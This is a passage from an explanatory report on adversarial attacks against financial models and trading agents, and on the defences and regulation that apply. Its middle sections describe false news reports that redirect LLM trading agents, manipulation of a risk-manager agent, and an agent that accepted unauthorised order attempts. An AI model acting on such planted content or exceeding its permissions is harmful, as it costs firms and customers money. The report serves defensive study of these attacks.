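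average over all examples of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the model with settings θ, x is an input, y is the correct answer and L is the model's error. The inner part finds the allowed change δ that most increases the error on each example. The outer part adjusts θ to reduce that error. In practice, researchers often just add perturbed examples, with their correct labels, to the training data.

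Nehemya and colleagues retrained their forecasting model on data in which 40% of the examples contained the perturbation. The attacker then got a "rise" prediction for about 70% of inputs, down from over 90%. Since half the predictions would be "rise" without an attack, the retraining roughly halved the attack's effect. But the model's accuracy on unaltered data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%, which cut its advantage over guessing by about half.

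Suppose a trader gains $100 from each correct forecast and loses $100 from each wrong one. Over 1,000 forecasts, the original model earns about $40,000 and the retrained one $20,000. Under attack, the original model is right about half the time and earns nothing. Even if attacks never reduce the retrained model's earnings, it is the better choice only when the attacker is active more than half the time. The test used the same perturbation for retraining and for the attack, so a different one might do more damage.

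### Adversarial training on loan applications

Retraining cost much less accuracy in credit scoring. Niewzwaag and colleagues trained each of their models on a mix of 80% unaltered and 20% perturbed loan records, then tested it against several attacks. The gradient attack moves each changeable field in the direction that most helps the applicant, DeepFool looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision, and the last attack sets some fields to extreme values without consulting the model. The table gives the ROC AUC of the transformer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

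| Perturbed examples in training | Unaltered data | Gradient attack | DeepFool | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| Gradient attack | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Extreme values | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| All of these | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training a model on one attack often gave little protection against a different kind, and training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced results. Niewzwaag and colleagues found the same pattern in loans from Prosper, another American online lender.

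The score of 0.980 is suspiciously high, because the model ranked applicants better after the attack than before it. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack changes fields by a fixed amount, which the retrained model learns to recognise. The attack also appears to have altered only the bad loans, since the models recognised exactly as many good loans with the attack as without it. If so, any trace of the alteration would identify a bad loan. The trace would be less useful if good borrowers also exaggerated, or if dishonest ones varied the size of their lies. The improvement against DeepFool is more believable, because DeepFool's changes are small and vary between applicants.

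Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, tested defences against the stronger Constrained Adaptive Attack. These are their results for Lending Club loans:

| Model | Bad loans recognised, unaltered data: standard training | Adversarial training | Bad loans recognised under attack: standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 73.9% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
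| RLN | 68.3% | 69.5% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 65.5% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 15.6% | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training nearly eliminated two models' vulnerability to attack, did little for VIME and badly damaged TabNet and STG. TabNet then classified every bad loan as good. STG had been the most resistant model without the defence, so a lender using STG would have made it much worse by adding adversarial training.

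Even the two successes need a further check, because a model can recognise more bad loans simply by refusing more applicants. These percentages don't measure how many good borrowers it turns away.

Simonetto and colleagues also trained models on artificial loan records. One simple method, Cutmix, makes a new record by combining half the fields of one loan with the remaining fields of another with the same outcome. Cutmix was often the best addition to adversarial training, but no method was best for every model and data set.

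### Why prices and loans give different results

The logistic regression example at the start suggests one reason. In that example, an applicant who could alter fields carrying half the total weight could add 0.2 to the log-odds. Adversarial training lowers the weights on changeable fields, and if it halves them, the applicant can add only 0.1. The model can make up for much of the lost information by relying more on fields the applicant can't change, which were 19 of the 28 in the Lending Club data used for the Constrained Adaptive Attack.

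A price-forecasting model can't rely on inputs that are safe from the attacker, because someone who controls the feed can change every price. It can resist only by responding less to small price movements, which also contain most of the information it uses. This probably explains much of the difference in accuracy, although the studies also used different models, attacks and training methods.

### Training on adverse markets

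A trading system can also learn from simulated difficult markets. In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a neural network that generates artificial prices from 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates. During training, an adversary changes the indicators to make the trading agent lose as much as possible, while the agent learns to trade in the resulting markets. The agent can't see the changes and has to infer the state of the market from prices.

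Xia and colleagues tested the agent on real data from 2021 to 2024 for nine exchange-traded funds, which hold shares, commodities or currencies. Its annual return averaged 16.5% across the funds, against 9.7% for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. With random changes in place of the adversary's, the average was 12.0%, so the adversary's choice of harmful conditions seems to have helped. Training took about 22 hours per fund.

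However, the adversary changed economic conditions rather than the data feed, and nobody attacked the agent during the test, so the results are more about changing markets than false data. One of the comparison methods is closer to an attack on a feed because its adversary adds noise directly to the agent's inputs. The agent trained this way earned an average of 8.9% a year, compared with 10.4% for the same agent trained without an adversary, although its worst losses from a peak were somewhat smaller. This is further evidence that resistance to altered prices reduces profit somewhat.

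### Designing safer trading agents

A firm can defend trading agents that read news by choosing a more capable language model or changing how several agents work together. A more capable model helps more against some attacks than others. Wang and Saxena replayed their strongest attacks on GPT-4o, a larger relative of GPT-4o-mini. Invented indicators and claims attributed to several sources stopped working, because GPT-4o could compare them with the real indicators it had received, but false reports of specific events still changed 93% of its decisions. False event reports changed 43% of GPT-5's decisions, and invented indicators changed 60%.

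Wang and Saxena also built three teams of agents from GPT-4o-mini. In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader. In the hub, three analysts examine the company's finances, its technical indicators and market sentiment, and an aggregator combines their reports for the trader. In the debate, three analysts discuss the news for two rounds and the trader reads the whole discussion. The researchers tested each design on eight stocks with five kinds of false information:

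| Design | Decisions changed by a false event report | Average for all five kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 100% | 75% |
| Chain | 12% | 28% |
| Hub | 12% | 9% |
| Debate | 100% | 74% |

These figures compare each team's decision under attack with the single agent's decision without one. The debate team did even worse, at 84%, when compared with its own decisions without an attack. The false claim appeared in the analysts' reports in every design. In the hub and the chain, the trader received a cautious summary and usually didn't act on the claim. In the debate, the analysts repeated the claim to one another until it looked like a consensus.

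The hub might ignore many true reports along with false ones, because both could contain the same words. In Wang and Saxena's test on ordinary news, it made the same decision as the single agent for all eight stocks, but they did not test it on genuine reports of a sudden event. The hub also needs five model calls for each decision instead of one, and the price may move while they run.

A team of agents also depends on its final reviewer, the risk manager. Ren and colleagues report that in tests by Na and colleagues, attackers who directly manipulated the risk manager reversed its decision on more than 95% of the days when an attack was possible. Majority voting failed once the attacker controlled most of the agents.

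Cautious trading rules protect an agent only in some situations. Wang and Saxena tested three settings on five stocks, and false reports changed 70% of decisions under the aggressive setting, 55% under the medium one and 28% under the conservative one. The conservative agent never changed a planned hold, but false reports changed 70% of its decisions on the two stocks it had planned to buy.

A position limit can reduce the damage even when the agent believes a false report. Wang and Saxena recommend limits of this kind but haven't tested them. Their agent had $20,000 to spend and typically committed about $16,000 after a false report. If each trade based on an unconfirmed report were limited to $2,000, a 5% fall in the share price would cost $100 instead of $800. The limit would also reduce the gain from a true report by the same proportion. It should apply to all reports of the same event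 combined. Otherwise, eight false reports could still lead the agent to spend $16,000.

Such limits need to be enforced outside the language model. In an experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, an agent that could place orders directly accepted all 36 attempts to make it act without permission. With the rules written into its instructions, it accepted 20. When a separate program with fixed rules had to approve each order, the program blocked all 36 attempts and approved all eight legitimate orders. This check protects against forbidden trades, but the agent's permissions may still allow a purchase based on false news.

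### How to test a defence

A defence that stops an existing attack may fail once the attacker knows about it. A fair test therefore recalculates the attack with the defence in place. Nehemya and colleagues' detectors did poorly even though the researchers assumed that the attacker couldn't adapt, which favoured the defence. Niewzwaag and colleagues don't specify whether they recalculated their attacks for each retrained model. If they didn't, their results may overstate the protection.

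Tests of a defence also have to use strong, realistic attacks. A random forest seemed resistant to altered loan applications until researchers tried changes they had designed to fool a neural network. Among models with standard training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between resistance to attacks that ignore feature constraints and resistance to attacks that obey them. A lender that tested only with the first kind of attack could therefore choose the wrong model.

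False alarms need as much attention as missed attacks, because a filter that blocked all news would stop every false report. Wang and Saxena propose comparing defences at the same false-alarm rate on genuine news. They also recommend reporting how attack success changes as the filter becomes stricter, since results at a single setting can hide a poor trade-off. The genuine news should include sudden events such as real arrests and resignations, because these most resemble the attacks.

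Losses from an attack can be hard to see without a direct comparison because, as Rizvani and colleagues point out, the trading system may still make a profit, just a smaller one. In a simulation, researchers can run the system with and without the defence on attacked and unaltered versions of the same data. They need to repeat this for many attack dates, because one changed trade can alter the portfolio for months.

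A defence can raise a model's accuracy and still reduce the lender's profit. When Niewzwaag and colleagues trained their transformer on gradient attacks, its accuracy on unaltered loans rose from 82.4% to 84.6%. It approved about 89% of good loans, up from 84%, but rejected only 68% of bad ones, down from 76%. In the earlier example, a repaid loan earns $1,200 and a default costs $6,000. At those figures, if 20 of 100 applicants would default, the retrained model would approve about 3.7 more good loans, which earn $4,400, and 1.5 more bad ones, which lose $9,000. The lender would be about $4,600 worse off, though it could recover most of that by adjusting its cut-off.

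## What do the law and financial supervisors require?

Firms have more reason to pay for defences if a supervisor expects them. But few rules for firms mention adversarial perturbations, and much of the law that applies targets the attacker.

### Falsifying a record

Section 1014 of the US federal criminal code prohibits knowingly making a false statement to influence a bank, credit union or mortgage lender. In *United States v. Wells* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors don't have to prove the statement was material, meaning capable of affecting the lender's decision. A small lie on a loan application, such as stating an income of $52,700 instead of $50,000, is therefore a crime even if the model would have approved the loan anyway.

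Section 1014 protects only the lenders it lists, which may not include an online lender that isn't a bank and makes only personal loans. Prosecutors could charge the applicant with wire fraud instead, but would then have to prove that the lie was material.

A false statement on an application form can be an offence even if only software reads it. The American offence depends on the applicant's purpose, not on whether an employee believed the statement. The United Kingdom's Fraud Act 2006 explicitly covers false representations made to machines.

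An intruder who alters prices on their way to a trading firm breaks computer-crime law, even if no one trades on the altered prices. A dishonest broker who alters the data is entitled to handle it, so prosecutors would more likely charge fraud than a computer crime.

For false posts and filings, the main American rule is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which bans deception in connection with buying or selling securities. The SEC must prove that the person meant to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless. The rule covers half-truths too, which limits how far a company can soften the wording of its filings. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, also covers people who should have known that the information they spread was false, even if they didn't trade.

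### Misleading through real orders

The Dodd-Frank Act bans spoofing, which it defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the ...". The ban covers futures and some other derivatives, but not shares. In guidance from 2013, the CFTC explained that a single instance can violate the ban, but that a violation requires more than recklessness. Traders often cancel orders for honest reasons, so a case depends on whether the trader already intended to cancel when placing the order.

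An optimised attack might not be spoofing, because a real attacker willing to let every order trade would have no intent to cancel. In the simulation by Goldblum and colleagues, the attacker's orders stayed in the book until they traded.

Prosecutors would then need a broader rule. For shares, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans trades that move a price or create an appearance of activity if they are made to induce others to trade. American courts disagree about whether a bad purpose alone can make genuine trades manipulative.

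Intent is also harder to prove when the orders are small. In Coscia's case, the jury could consider the size of his orders, how quickly he cancelled them and his programmer's testimony. Small orders on both sides of the order book would look much more like ordinary trading.

The best evidence of intent might be the attacker's own code, since a program written to make another firm's forecasts as wrong as possible would be hard to explain innocently. A learning agent like Byrd's, which was rewarded only for profit, would leave no such evidence. Prosecutors would have to show what its owners knew, for instance that they had seen it manipulate prices in tests and used it anyway. That might amount to recklessness, which is enough under the CFTC's general anti-fraud rule but not under the spoofing ban.

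The Market Abuse Regulation bans orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and it specifically mentions algorithmic strategies. Because the ban depends mainly on the effect of the orders, a regulator can impose a fine without proving intent. The companion directive requires member states to make manipulation a crime, but this requirement covers only intentional and serious cases. Traders have a defence if they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts.

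In the EU, it is difficult to show that an attacker's orders gave a misleading signal. Suppose the orders add 0.4% to the order book, anyone can trade with them, and only one firm's model makes a wrong forecast. The attacker could argue that the orders showed real supply and demand and that the model was poor. Norway's Supreme Court faced a similar argument, under an earlier version of the EU rules, when it upheld the acquittal of two day traders.

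### Changing one's circumstances

An applicant who pays off a credit card to get a better score has done nothing wrong. It is less clear whether this holds if the applicant borrowed the money from a relative who wants it back next month. An applicant who leaves that loan off a form asking for all debts gives false information, but if the form asks only about card balances, every answer may be true.

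In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that section 1014 covers false statements but not true ones that mislead. Prosecutors could still charge bank fraud if the applicant planned to deceive the lender. A lender can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking a broader question, such as whether the applicant owes money to anyone, including family.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has the most specific requirement for firms. It classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make the model err, which the Act calls "adversarial examples".

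These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date for credit scoring and similar uses to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 15, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

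Even then, the Act will set no minimum level of robustness and prescribe no test, so a developer could test with one of the weak attacks that made a random forest look safe. It's unclear whether a loan applicant counts as an unauthorised third party, since the lender invites applicants to fill in the form. The Act explicitly mentions adversarial examples, which suggests that a computed change to an application would be covered. An invented salary is less clearly covered, because it may exploit the lack of a payslip check rather than a weakness in the model.

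The list of high-risk uses doesn't include share trading or the scoring of companies, so Article 15's robustness requirement doesn't apply to price-forecasting models or trading agents. The credit-scoring category also excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, even though a lender may depend on one to catch altered applications.

### Cybersecurity and trading controls

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, investment firms and trading venues since 17 January 2025. Firms must protect the authenticity and integrity of their data, including data in transit. They must also look for unusual activity, test their systems and report major incidents. DORA would clearly be relevant if an intruder altered a price feed, but a change of a few cents might do too little damage to count as a major incident.

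DORA has no specific rule on adversarial inputs to models. A false post, a misleading order or a false loan application reaches the firm through a system that is working as intended, so there may be no security incident to report.

Separate EU rules for algorithmic trading require firms to limit the price, size and number of their orders, and to be able to cancel all of them at once. These controls apply regardless of why an order is bad, so they can limit the loss from a manipulated forecast. But they would not stop a purchase of ordinary size based on such a forecast, and a firm can comply without checking whether anyone has tampered with its model's inputs.

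### American guidance for banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued SR 11-7 in 2011. It was the main American guidance on models until 17 April 2026, when the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance recommends that banks assess the quality of a model's inputs, compare its predictions with what happened, and consider whether several models depend on the same data. It applies the same principles to data and models bought from vendors. These steps could reveal some attacks, but the guidance doesn't discuss deliberate changes to inputs.

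The old guidance came closer, because it recommended checking how small changes in inputs affect a model's output and warned that unexpectedly large effects can mean the model is unstable. The new sections on development and validation don't include this advice. A bank that followed the old advice by changing inputs at random or one at a time could still have missed an attack.

The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover fixed rules, such as a test that excludes loans more than 60 days overdue, or generative AI and AI agents, and therefore doesn't cover trading agents. It is also weaker than an ordinary rule, because examiners won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance to national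 banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap for newer systems by giving its examiners a framework for reviewing "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI, in areas that include credit decisions and market activities (OCC, 2026). Under this framework, a simple agent that can start transactions may deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts text. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework's cybersecurity part covers the integrity of data and models, and suggests treating an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit. However, the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

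The OCC's spring 2026 risk report listed data poisoning, one of these attacks, among the challenges of advanced AI (Goodwin, *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026). Banks can use a voluntary Treasury framework with 230 control objectives (American Banker, *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*). In September, state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, received a set of questions and risk levels for AI examinations (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

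Examiners may now find it harder to press a bank on these points. In August 2026, the agencies adopted a rule on when they can criticise a bank's practices. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants them to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for such criticism, arguing that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

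### British expectations

The UK kept its own version of the Market Abuse Regulation after leaving the EU, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its main guidance on bank models is SS1/23, a statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The statement took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. It covers data quality, testing, independent validation and monitoring, but doesn't treat deliberate manipulation of inputs as a separate risk. In an older statement, SS5/18, the Authority says it expects banks that trade by algorithm to test their programs and be able to shut them down quickly.

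The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. A lender whose credit model is easy to manipulate could therefore face questions about its general controls, but not about compliance with a specific robustness standard.

### Attacks that official guidance recognises

Supervisors who want to be more specific about these attacks can use the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American standards agency, published in March 2025. It includes evasion and poisoning, and for generative models it adds instructions hidden in material that the model reads. The taxonomy is voluntary, and it doesn't clearly cover an ordinary false report that misleads a trading agent, because such a report contains no hidden instruction.

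Other rules don't cover these attacks, partly because of how supervisors divide the work. Cybersecurity rules mainly address intruders, while guidance on models mainly addresses honest errors. Someone who carefully chooses the details on a loan application to mislead a model is neither breaking in nor making an honest error. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, told NIST in 2022 that attacks on AI often "fall through the cracks between current cybersecurity and risk frameworks" (American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*).

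### Reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, also require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to ask for them. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered. They help people correct mistakes and improve their credit, and make discrimination easier to detect, but they can also help an attacker.

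The duty applies to complex models too, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it added that lenders using AI can't rely on a standard checklist of reasons when the listed reasons don't fit. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*), but the withdrawal notice didn't dispute their content, according to the National Consumer Law Center's summary. The duty itself comes from the Act and the regulation. Changes to Regulation B in force since 21 July 2026 concern discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes (Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*).

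Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with a 45% predicted chance of repayment because the cut-off is 50%, and sends a notice giving low income as the main reason. The applicant needs to add 0.2 to the log-odds of repayment. If income has a weight of 0.4 per standard deviation, and the standard deviation is $20,000, another $10,000 of income would be enough. The applicant can learn from the notice which field to change, even though it doesn't include the weight or the cut-off. The applicant might look for a better-paid job or ask for a smaller loan, but could also apply again with a falsely inflated salary.

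The reasons a lender gives must be accurate, so it can't protect a vulnerable field by naming a different one. However, the official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. It also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful. An applicant therefore learns much less about the model than the attackers do in most credit-scoring experiments.

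Lenders can also use software to compare a second application with the first, because Regulation B requires them to keep consumer applications for 25 months. An income that rises by $10,000 within a week of a refusal is a good reason to ask for a payslip. If the applicant can't provide one, the lender can cite "unable to verify income", one of the reasons on the CFPB's sample form. An applicant who goes to another lender avoids this comparison, but the first lender's reasons may be a poor guide to the second lender's model.
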